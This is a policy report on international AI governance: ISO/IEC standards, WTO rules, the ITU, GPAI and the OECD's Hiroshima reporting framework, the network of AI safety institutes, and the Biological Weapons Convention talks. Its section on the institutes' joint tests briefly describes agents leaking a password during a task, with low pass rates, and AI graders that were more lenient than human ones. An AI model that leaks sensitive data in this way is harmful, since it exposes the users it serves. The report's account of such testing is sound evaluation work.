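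The costs are spread across so many national bodies and employers that no single budget shows them. This makes a committee cheap to start, and SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 it had 31 participating members and six published standards. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observers and 40 publications, with 61 more projects in development. A third of its member countries are developing countries.

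Selling standards means that people have to pay to read rules that a law may rely on. The European Union's highest court ruled in March 2024 that the public has a right of access to standards that support EU law. AI systems also put pressure on sales because they can reproduce or summarise copyrighted texts. ANSI (2026) reported that some standards developers prohibit any use of their texts with AI, while others are negotiating licences.

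### From proposal to publication

An ISO standard goes through six stages, which ISO describes in its guide to voting. A member first proposes a project, and the committee's participating members have about three months to vote on it. A majority must approve it, and at least five must promise to contribute experts. A working group then writes a draft. Its members act as individuals rather than as national delegates, so a Japanese engineer may disagree with the Japanese standards body.

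The national bodies take over at the committee stage, when they comment on the draft and vote until they reach consensus. ISO then sends the text to all its members for a 12-week enquiry. To pass, the draft needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. A final yes-or-no vote lasts eight weeks and has the same thresholds. Publication is the sixth stage. Each country usually has a national committee, called a mirror committee, which decides how the country votes.

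ISO projects have a default schedule of three years or an accelerated one of two, counted from when members approve the project. A project that misses its deadlines can lose its place in the programme, though committees can grant extensions. SC 42 agreed to launch a ballot on a taxonomy of AI methods in April 2023. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that in October 2024 the committee gave the project nine more months, until April 2027, over the United Kingdom's objection. The draft reached public enquiry in June 2026.

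### A finished standard: ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run part of its work. SC 42 formed an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft standard was under review. Public comment on the draft in Britain closed on 2 January 2023, and the final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023. ISO and the IEC published the standard on 18 December, 38 months after SC 42 approved the project plan and more than four years after it formed the advisory group.

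*ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, published in part by iTeh Standards (2023), requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It applies to a hospital that buys an AI tool as much as to the company that built it. The standard lets each organisation choose its own methods for managing risk. It therefore did not go out of date when chatbots arrived, but a company can satisfy it and still release a dangerous model.

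Private auditors, not ISO, check whether companies follow ISO standards, and companies show the resulting certificates to customers. In July 2025 SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what auditors of AI management systems must know and do. Certification partly serves the purpose that peer review serves at FATF, but the auditor assesses a company instead of a government, and the company chooses and pays the auditor.

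Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that 42001 was beginning to catch on, unlike most AI standards. Europe's standards bodies have also adopted it, and Slovenia published the European version in May 2026. However, the European bodies have judged other international standards inadequate for the AI Act and are writing their own.

### A live one: ISO/IEC 42119-8

Singapore is leading a project on how to test generative AI systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots. In April 2026, while SC 42 was meeting in Singapore, the government announced that it had proposed the first international standard of this kind (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). ISO's vote on whether to start the project had already closed on 10 June 2025, and the German standards body gives 12 September 2025 as the start date.

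The draft covers two main ways of testing. In red teaming, testers try to provoke a system into harmful or wrong answers. In benchmarking, they give it fixed tasks and score the results against a set target. Testers now do both in many different ways, so buyers cannot easily compare companies' results. The proposal, which BSI has opened for comment in Britain as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, cites the joint tests run by government AI safety institutes as a practice to build on. It leaves out attacks such as poisoning a model's training data.

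The proposal also leaves out numbers, such as how many prompts a tester should try. One laboratory could try 200 prompts and another 20,000, and both could follow the specification. Leaving out the numbers makes the specification easier to agree on and slower to become outdated, but results will be comparable only if someone else sets them.

In mid-2026 ISO listed the project at stage 20.00, which means it was on SC 42's work programme and a working group was preparing the draft. The national bodies had not yet voted on a text. ISO plans to publish it as a technical specification, a type of document for subjects not yet settled enough for a full international standard. If the project keeps to ISO's usual schedules, the specification will appear between late 2027 and late 2028.

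### What counts as an international standard

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives ISO's work legal weight, much as the SPS Agreement does for Codex. It applies to technical regulations, which are compulsory rules about products. A regulation that follows an international standard has a similar presumption in its favour. A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, but may have to justify its own rule if another member complains.

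The agreement names no standards bodies, but in November 2000 the committee of WTO members that oversees it adopted six principles for developing international standards:

- Transparency: the body publishes its plans and drafts and leaves time for comments.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members can take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the procedure favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
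- Effectiveness and relevance: the standards meet real regulatory and market needs and do not distort competition.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of others.
- Development: the body helps poorer countries to take part.

A dispute over tinned tuna showed how strictly the WTO might apply these principles. The United States restricted the use of a "dolphin-safe" label, and Mexico argued that the US should have used the standard of an international dolphin conservation agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body relied on the principle of openness to rule that this was not an international standard, because new countries could join the agreement only by invitation.

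FATF and the Basel Committee would probably fail the same test, although neither needs trade law for its standards to matter. A new AI body founded by a few like-minded governments would also fail if it admitted others only by invitation. The test does not require a treaty, so a private association open to every country could pass, but it would still have to explain why its work did not duplicate SC 42's.

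Governments disagree about which organisations count as international standards bodies. The United States has long argued that any body that follows the six principles can write international standards, including US-based ones such as the engineers' association IEEE. EU law on standardisation defines only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standards bodies. The United States could therefore recognise a new body that the EU does not.

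The agreement also applies only to products, whereas most people use AI models as a service over the internet. The WTO's separate agreement on services mentions international standards more briefly, and it too covers only standards from bodies open to all WTO members.

### The ITU and the Seoul Statement

The ITU can approve a technical text faster than ISO. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, members have four weeks to object, and without serious objections the text becomes a recommendation. Drafting can still take years. In 2025 the ITU approved a recommendation on benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It covers how to design benchmarks but sets no safety threshold.

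In July 2026 the ITU launched a group on trust and identity for people and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. When an agent logs in to a bank or hospital, the institution needs to know whose agent it is, what it may do and how to stop it. The group is backed by 54 governments, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, and passes its specifications to the study group that writes the ITU's security standards. That study group has increased its projects on agents from eight to 25 in a year. Countries that borrow from the World Bank sent 29 of the 42 government delegations to its June meeting, so poorer countries were better represented there than at most standards bodies.

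The ITU, ISO and the IEC already coordinate through a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation. On 2 December 2025 they issued a joint statement on AI at a summit in Seoul, which drew over 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* reports that they promised to consider social questions in technical work, study how standards affect human rights, involve more kinds of people in the process and work with companies on training. These promises address long-standing complaints about standards work, but they carry no deadlines or targets, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the three organisations have kept them.

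### Who has time to write standards

Critics complain most about the slow pace. Experts who spoke to Roberts and Ziosi variously said that an ISO standard usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months. Efforts to include more people have slowed some groups further, because newcomers who attend irregularly reopen questions that others thought were settled.

Large technology companies have the resources to take part in standards work over long periods. One interviewee compared company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another said a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Each country has one vote in ISO, but a multinational can place its employees on several countries' mirror committees. Delegations from poorer countries are smaller and often abstain.

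A vote on Microsoft's document format showed how far a company could go to influence this system. ISO and the IEC allow some existing standards to skip the early stages and go straight to the enquiry vote. In 2006 Ecma International, an industry association, used this fast track to submit the format, in a text of about 6,000 pages. Shortly before Sweden voted, some twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish national committee. The Swedish body later annulled the result. The draft narrowly failed in September 2007, with 53 per cent of participating members in favour and 26 per cent of all votes against. After revisions it passed in 2008 with 75 per cent in favour. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed and lost.

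Engineers in standards committees have to settle disagreements on technical grounds, which works badly for questions of value. For example, American employers use a rule of thumb that a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to apply in Britain. SC 42's report on bias avoided the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness. The committee cannot always avoid questions of value, and in 2026 its members were voting on a draft standard about "AI-enhanced nudging", the use of AI to steer people's choices.

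### Frontier AI and the American project

SC 42 has done little on frontier AI. In its 2025 plan, the group on computing methods listed "potential AGI related topic" as work for five or more years ahead (AGI is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). When Roberts and Ziosi did their interviews, companies such as OpenAI were largely absent from the committees. These companies' products work without shared standards, and the companies preferred to work with faster groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023.

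Some of that work is now entering the formal system. In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join a project on the distinct risks of frontier AI, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. INCITS, an ANSI-accredited American developer of information technology standards, is running the project, which aims to produce a framework covering every step of risk management. Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, publicly backed it.

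INCITS also runs the American mirror committee for SC 42, so the United States could later offer the framework to ISO and the IEC, perhaps through the fast-track procedure. The text would draw on the knowledge of the companies that know these models best, but those companies would also have helped make its main choices before other countries received it. China, the other main home of frontier developers, would have no vote before the text reached ISO.

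### Keeping to settled matters

Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and similar bodies leave frontier issues to others and write higher-level standards on established problems, which they call the "trailing edge". These bodies would also partner with faster groups that can write detailed specifications. A standard might call for developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, while AI safety institutes or industry groups would describe the tests and update them as models change. MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, is already an official partner of SC 42, but the committee's links to the government institutes appeared weak.

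They considered replacing the old bodies, as happened when the Internet Engineering Task Force outpaced ISO on internet standards in the 1980s and 1990s. They rejected the idea because safety standards need outside pressure, and ISO already has ties to regulators and a working certification system. They also thought a much faster ISO would lose the careful procedures that make governments trust it.

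This division of work makes sensible use of each group's strengths, and ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a general standard can survive a change in technology. But the hardest decisions would move into the detailed specifications. Whoever chooses the tests and the passing score largely decides which models count as safe, and a safety institute or an industry group does not have to admit every country or publish its drafts. Developers might then follow its specifications, but a government that wrote them into law could not count on the WTO to treat them as international standards.

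## AI bodies at the OECD and a network of AI institutes without a host

Governments also cooperate on AI outside ISO, the IEC and the ITU, partly through the OECD. The OECD absorbed a separate partnership on AI in 2024 and runs a scheme in which developers report how they manage risks. The government institutes that test AI models cooperate through a network that has no host organisation or staff of its own.

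### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) grew out of a Canadian and French plan for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary sympathetic to the OECD, recounts that every G7 member except the United States backed the plan at the 2019 summit in Biarritz. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition to isolate China. The founders changed the name because the Trump administration wanted no association with climate change. The administration also supported the OECD as host, to keep the partnership close to the OECD's work on AI. GPAI started that year with 15 members, including India, Singapore and the European Union.

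Canada and France welcomed the OECD's legal and administrative help, but they wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. They therefore gave the substantive work to two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris, which ran working groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Other members felt that the two founders controlled everything important.

The centres also made GPAI hard to fund, because governments can rarely give money to another government's institute. Countries had joined on the understanding that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Uncertain funding led to frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

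Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that policy belonged to officials meeting at places like the OECD, and wanted GPAI to produce practical tools. Meanwhile, the OECD's AI staff and experts were producing practical work of their own, including a definition of AI and a way of tracking AI incidents. Experts who wanted results moved towards the OECD, which was in effect competing with GPAI while hosting it.

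The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that expired in December 2023. According to a concept note by GPAI (2024), members failed to agree on a new one and obtained a six-month extension to 30 June 2024. A working group then proposed that they either keep GPAI's structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or merge with the OECD's AI programme. Members chose the merger in March. The final text went to ministers on 26 June, four days before the extension ended, and they had two days to object.

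### What the merger changed

The OECD (2024) announced the new partnership in July, at a meeting of ministers in New Delhi. It kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries, including six that did not belong to the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. These six have the same rights in GPAI as the OECD's members. GPAI's plenary meets twice a year and decides by consensus on the work programme, publications and new members. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups attend without a vote.

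One OECD secretariat replaced the two that had worked in parallel. The OECD's core budget now covers most of the cost, and countries outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year, down from about €54,000. According to the concept note, nationals of every GPAI member would also be able to apply for jobs in the secretariat. The new arrangement cost a country such as Senegal less and gave it more influence over the OECD's work on AI.

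In return, GPAI gave up its separate secretariat and agreed to work under the OECD's rules of procedure. Its members approve its budget, but that budget is part of the OECD's, and only OECD members sit on the council that adopts the OECD's full budget. FATF, by contrast, has its own budget and could in principle take it elsewhere. Science|Business, a research policy news site, wrote that the merger made GPAI "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which outsiders could influence policy.

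Canada and France lost the most control. Their centres, along with a third in Tokyo, sit on the steering group that prepares the plenary's decisions, but are only observers in the plenary. The centres need the plenary's approval to publish anything under the GPAI name. They can use a related brand for work outside the agreed programme, after giving members three weeks to comment. Their governments still fund them.

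The merger has not yet widened membership much. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists 46 countries and the European Union. The only additions since 2024 are Malta and Saudi Arabia, both rich, although the ministers had said they would look particularly for low- and middle-income countries. Senegal is still the only African member. The other entry requirements are probably a bigger obstacle than the fee. An applicant must endorse the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and win the agreement of every existing member.

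### The OECD AI Principles

The recommendation that applicants must endorse contains the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD's council adopted in May 2019. The OECD calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under the five principles, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be robust and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Five more recommendations are for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. Like the OECD's other recommendations, the text is not legally binding.

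The OECD revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had come into wide use. It expanded the text on false and misleading content, and called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that causes harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also put more weight on compatibility between countries' rules.

The G20 drew on the OECD principles for its own AI principles in June 2019, so China has endorsed much of the text without joining the OECD. The EU's AI Act also uses a definition of an AI system close to the OECD's. But the principles are too general to test a product against. For example, they include robustness but don't specify which tests a developer should run or what result is good enough.

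### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 tried to be more specific in 2023, when Japan held the presidency. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with 11 actions such as testing for risks before release and reporting incidents. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento promised to develop ways to monitor how companies applied the code. They asked the OECD for support, and it wrote a common questionnaire, tested it that summer and launched it in February 2025.

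Organisations fill in the questionnaire once a year and the OECD publishes the answers in full. In 2025 it published 25 reports. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French technology magazine Alliancy, called this a modest result for an initiative backed by the world's main economies.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting form in Paris on 28 May (OECD 2026). It is simpler, mixes tick-boxes with written answers, and asks different questions of companies that build models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only use them. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, many small French firms, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The list did not include Google, Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese developer, though organisations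 can report without pledging.

By September, 31 organisations had submitted reports, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026). The questions cover seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting to the public
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content and its origin
- research and investment
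- advancing human and global interests.

The OECD published the first detailed findings, which concern AI agents, in *Governing agentic AI* on 1 December. It reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use agents, and that 20 of those described specific ways of identifying the risks agents bring. Only eight said they assess the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. Assessing the whole system matters because the same model can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a company's payment system. One of the eight, a tiny firm, checks what each AI tool could do without a person acting.

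These figures measure what organisations chose to write about themselves, so a company that didn't report a practice may still follow it. Companies that volunteered are also likely to be more careful than those that didn't, so the sample probably makes the industry look more careful than it is.

The OECD's staff designed the form, run the website and analyse the answers. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD says that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it follows the code of conduct.

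The OECD can remove an organisation from the Hiroshima framework if it stops reporting, gives false information or acts against what it reported. But only the organisation's own representative vouches for its report, and nobody verifies it, so evidence of false information or a breach would have to come from elsewhere, such as a journalist, a former employee or a court case. By contrast, FATF sends assessors to a country to test its answers, and even a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 requires an outside auditor.

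The reports still have some use, because competitors, customers and researchers can compare companies' answers to the same questions, and a false public statement can embarrass a company later. A standards body could also use the reports to see which practices are already common enough to write into a standard.

### A network of institutes

Britain set up the first government institute for testing advanced AI models in November 2023, and other governments followed. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to connect them. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The membership was the same in July 2026.

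The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year. The American institute changed its name again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

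The network's main practical work has been three joint tests of AI models, which the institutes ran more to learn how to test models than to rank them. The first took place in November 2024. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second, in which nine members examined whether models' safeguards hold in different languages and whether an AI model can replace human graders.

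The third, in 2025, was the largest and dealt with agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) that Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes assembled about 160 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Kiswahili, Korean and Telugu. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contains a password. A safe agent leaves the password out or asks the user what to do.

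Two unnamed models acted as agents. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the larger model's best pass rate in any language as about 57 per cent and the smaller model's as about 35 per cent. The best results in the earlier test of ordinary conversation were around 99 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference in safety because the two tests used different models and topics, and because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not work its tools. Averaged across the tests, safeguards were only slightly stronger in English than in other languages.

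Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then graded it. One AI grader disagreed with the people in about 23 per cent of cases and the other in about 28 per cent, and the AI graders were usually more lenient. AI graders are cheap, so test laboratories would like to use them, which makes this result directly relevant to any standard for testing agents.

Britain led a separate set of hacking tests, in which the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two models the same exercises and varied the settings. One model did worse when the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words), led to almost no extra successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate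 what they could do. The ISO project on testing generative AI leaves details like these open, and the network is one of the few places where governments can work them out together.

### What the lack of a secretariat has meant

The network has no common staff or budget, so each joint test has depended on a member willing to do most of the work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published record of all three exercises to trace what each institute did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading outputs to writing tasks on fraud and impersonation. Its staff are listed as co-authors of the report, but no document shows Kenya running a model itself.

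Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, money and access to models that testing requires. An institute that can only decide what to test cannot repeat a test or carry on when its partners lose interest. Their evidence comes from documents, so it may miss unrecorded work, and they say it does not settle whether Kenya could have run the tests alone. A secretariat with its own computing budget could give smaller members the chance to run their own tests, but one that only arranged meetings would not.

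The network also has little hold over its members, who face no consequences for missing its exercises. The United States did not take part in the second or third. But it still belongs to the network, whose first guide to good practice, completed in July 2026, builds on guidance from the American standards agency NIST. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the American absences have made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal." Still, Adan and colleagues counted only three published exercises as of November 2026.

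The guide advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It took 20 months from the network's first meeting, about as long as ICAO takes to agree a binding standard among 193 countries. Individual institutes took on some of the questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems, Canada about what testers should disclose, and France about what to do first when resources are short. Earlier in the year, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded that members had not agreed on how flexible a common template for test reports should be. Giving questions to individual institutes is a sensible way to divide work among ten busy agencies, but it produces separate papers more easily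 than an agreed text.

Several people had recommended a secretariat before the network first met. *Safer together*, a post by the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI website, compared three versions. A secretariat that rotated among members would spread influence but could lose files and direction with each move. One that stayed in a single country would be steadier but might look biased. One at the OECD or the UN would have credibility, legal immunity and a funding formula, but it would decide more slowly, focus less on frontier AI and have more difficulty getting developers to share their models.

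*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the US think tank IAPS, suggested a small permanent core of representatives from the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, with other members taking turns. Had members accepted this, half of the core would soon have represented a US government with other priorities. The closest match to the moving secretariat is the network's present coordinator, a national institute that took the role for 2026. The network's focus did shift, as the post had warned, but probably more because of a change of government in Washington than because the network lacked an office.

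### Could the OECD house AI standards?

The OECD already has much of what a standards body for AI would need. It has staff who have run GPAI and the Hiroshima framework, and a community of more than 500 outside experts. It tracks AI incidents reported in the world's media and keeps a database of national policies. The OECD notes that the UN's scientific panel on AI drew on both in its preliminary report in July 2026. It has housed FATF and the International Energy Agency for decades. However, none of its AI work involves testing models, so it would have to hire technical staff or rely on those at the national institutes.

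The main objection is that membership is narrow. GPAI has 46 of the UN's 193 member states. China is not among them, and only one is African. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) points out that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, was open to all 193. Most governments would receive an OECD rule that others had written, much as they did with its tax rules.

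An OECD body can admit countries outside the OECD, as FATF did with China, and GPAI's rules also allow it. When Science|Business asked about China in 2024, officials did not comment. New members need unanimous approval, so the United States, which had joined partly to isolate China, could block China's admission alone. The obstacle is therefore the members' choice more than the host's rules. The need for members' consent would probably also keep GPAI's standards from counting as international at the WTO, as in the tuna case.

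*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) matches three possible groups of countries to different kinds of standards. A group of like-minded states, close to the OECD's membership, would have speed and expertise but little legitimacy, and would suit safety thresholds for frontier models. A group built around the United States and China could agree on plans for responding to incidents. An open group like the one in SC 42 would be slower and less expert but widely trusted, and would suit shared methods for understanding how models work.

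Fort makes a fair case for starting small, but like-minded states seem the wrong group to set thresholds. A limit that applied only outside China would put the countries that kept it at a commercial disadvantage, and their developers would complain, as American banks did about Basel's capital rules. The OECD looks better suited to setting common methods of testing and reporting, which a country can adopt without giving anything up.

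The objection about membership is weakest for the network of institutes. Eight of its ten members are OECD countries or the European Union, and Singapore already belongs to GPAI, which leaves only Kenya outside. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue against centralizing AI governance because only loose networks can keep up with the technology. A small secretariat at the OECD would not require centralization. The institutes could keep their own laboratories and relations with developers, and share a few permanent staff and a fund for joint tests. GPAI's experience suggests settling the budget and notice period before the staff move in.

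## Biosecurity at the United Nations and the World Health Organization

Nearly every government takes part in two institutions that deal with dangerous biological agents. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans weapons made from germs and toxins, and a few UN disarmament officials in Geneva administer it. WHO, also in Geneva, advises laboratories on how to handle germs safely. Either could set biosecurity standards with a membership as broad as Codex has for food, but neither has a procedure like Codex's for writing them.

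### A treaty with a staff of four

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2024) counted 187 parties. These countries promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The negotiators gave the treaty no inspectors and no organisation, partly because the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme until the early 1990s, although it was one of the treaty's three official custodians, along with Britain and the United States.

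For three decades the convention had no staff of its own. In 2006 its review conference, which the parties hold roughly every five years, created the Implementation Support Unit inside the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. The unit started with three people. The parties pay for it, and the UN office provides administrative facilities (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2009). The arrangement resembles FATF's at the OECD but is much smaller.

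The Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention organises meetings, encourages countries outside the treaty to join and helps governments put it into national law. It also collects the annual reports in which parties are supposed to tell one another about their high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Only a little over half of the parties submit a report, and the unit has no authority to check the contents.

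The 2022 review conference added a fourth post, but only until 2027. Even the small Codex secretariat has five times as many people. The introductory booklet *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022) gives the convention's annual budget as just over $2.1 million, which covers meetings as well as salaries. Donors pay for much of the unit's other work, such as helping African governments write laws against biological weapons. The unit's mandate also depends on each review conference, as FATF's depended on its ministers until 2019.

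The parties share the costs by a formula, and some pay late or not at all. In March 2017 the three custodian governments warned the others that the money in hand would cover staff contracts only until the end of April, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017). The next year the parties set up a reserve of voluntary contributions to cover gaps until dues arrive. The reserve has helped, but delegates still complain about late payments.

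The UN cannot afford to rescue the unit. The United States owes the UN roughly $4 billion, and the Secretary-General has warned of "imminent financial collapse", according to Deseret News' *United Nations faces imminent financial crisis* (2026). The convention has a separate budget, so the American debt does not directly reduce the unit's funding. But the unit relies on the UN for offices, payroll and conference rooms, and cuts to these would harm its work.

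Governments made a very different choice for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, with its own legal personality and about 500 staff. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and in 2023 they confirmed that governments had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. *End of the first week* (CBW Events, 2024), a report on a BWC meeting by the analyst Richard Guthrie, cites an American estimate of about €82 million for the OPCW's annual budget.

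### The protocol that failed in 2001

The BWC's parties once came close to creating a similar organisation. In 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would let governments check on one another. By 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and high-containment laboratories, and created an organisation to visit some of these sites and investigate suspected violations.

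The United States rejected the text in July 2001 and said that amendments could not fix it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the visits would not catch a cheating government but would expose the secrets of honest companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters answered that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier than it would be under a treaty with no checks.

The American objection had some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and its operators can clean it before visitors arrive. Several other governments also had reservations about the text. Because the group worked by consensus, the American refusal ended the talks, and those governments never had to say whether they would have signed.

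### What the current talks would create

The parties returned to the question in 2022, when the review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The chair's October 2025 draft, *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025), proposed two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation.

Under the scientific mechanism, each party could nominate one expert to a review group, which would meet for four days a year to survey topics that governments had assigned. A committee of up to 25 experts would then turn the survey into findings and recommendations. Temporary groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions. The experts would serve as individuals and have no authority over policy. They would decide by consensus, but their reports would include minority views.

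These arrangements are more political than those of the expert panels that advise Codex. FAO and WHO convene those panels, whereas governments would nominate every member of the two standing BWC bodies, and the review conference would appoint the committee. The scientists could still warn governments about a dangerous technique, but the draft does not assign them to write rules for laboratories.

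The cooperation mechanism would pay for training, equipment and laboratory partnerships from a voluntary fund. Many developing countries joined the convention partly for its promise of scientific exchange and will not accept stronger controls without more help. The negotiators have reordered paragraphs so that the decisions creating the two mechanisms mirror each other.

The October draft would also have expanded the support unit from four people to seven and kept it operating unless the parties decided otherwise. The parties would have adopted a five-year budget with 5 per cent for contingencies and built their reserve up to a full year's costs. A government that had not met its commitments for three years or more might have been offered a payment plan, but the draft contains no penalty for non-payment. Another working group would have negotiated on verification, including whether to create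 a dedicated organisation.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

At the end of 2025 the negotiators had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events (2025). After their ninth session, in August 2026, the support unit calculated that they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent. A deal is not as close as that figure suggests. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that governments can abandon every agreed paragraph if the whole text fails, and that the hardest questions were still open.

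The most difficult of these disagreements is over exports. Some importing countries want a way to challenge governments that refuse to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon. Negotiators also disagreed about whether the new bodies should always work by consensus and what powers the annual meeting of parties should have. The United States objected to letting donors that are not parties, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it would probably not contribute separately if the EU could not.

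The parties disagreed even over how to refer to voluntary guidelines. In 2021, Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University in the United States and a network of science academies published the *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct. In the October draft, the parties would "welcome" the guidelines. By August 2026 the proposed verb was "acknowledge", Iran preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence.

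The consensus rule has also disrupted routine business. The parties' annual meeting in December 2025 was due to last three days and cover the budget and the support unit's report. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how Russia raised procedural objections for the third year running, and the meeting opened and closed on the same day. Governments submitted 44 papers, mostly in place of the speeches they could not give.

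Some governments also have too few people in Geneva to take part fully. In August the chair sped up the talks by splitting them into parallel small groups, but several delegations had only one person available and could not follow every group.

The working group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the review conference will consider the result in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he was optimistic but that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates were already discussing whether to move work on biological weapons to another forum, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use.

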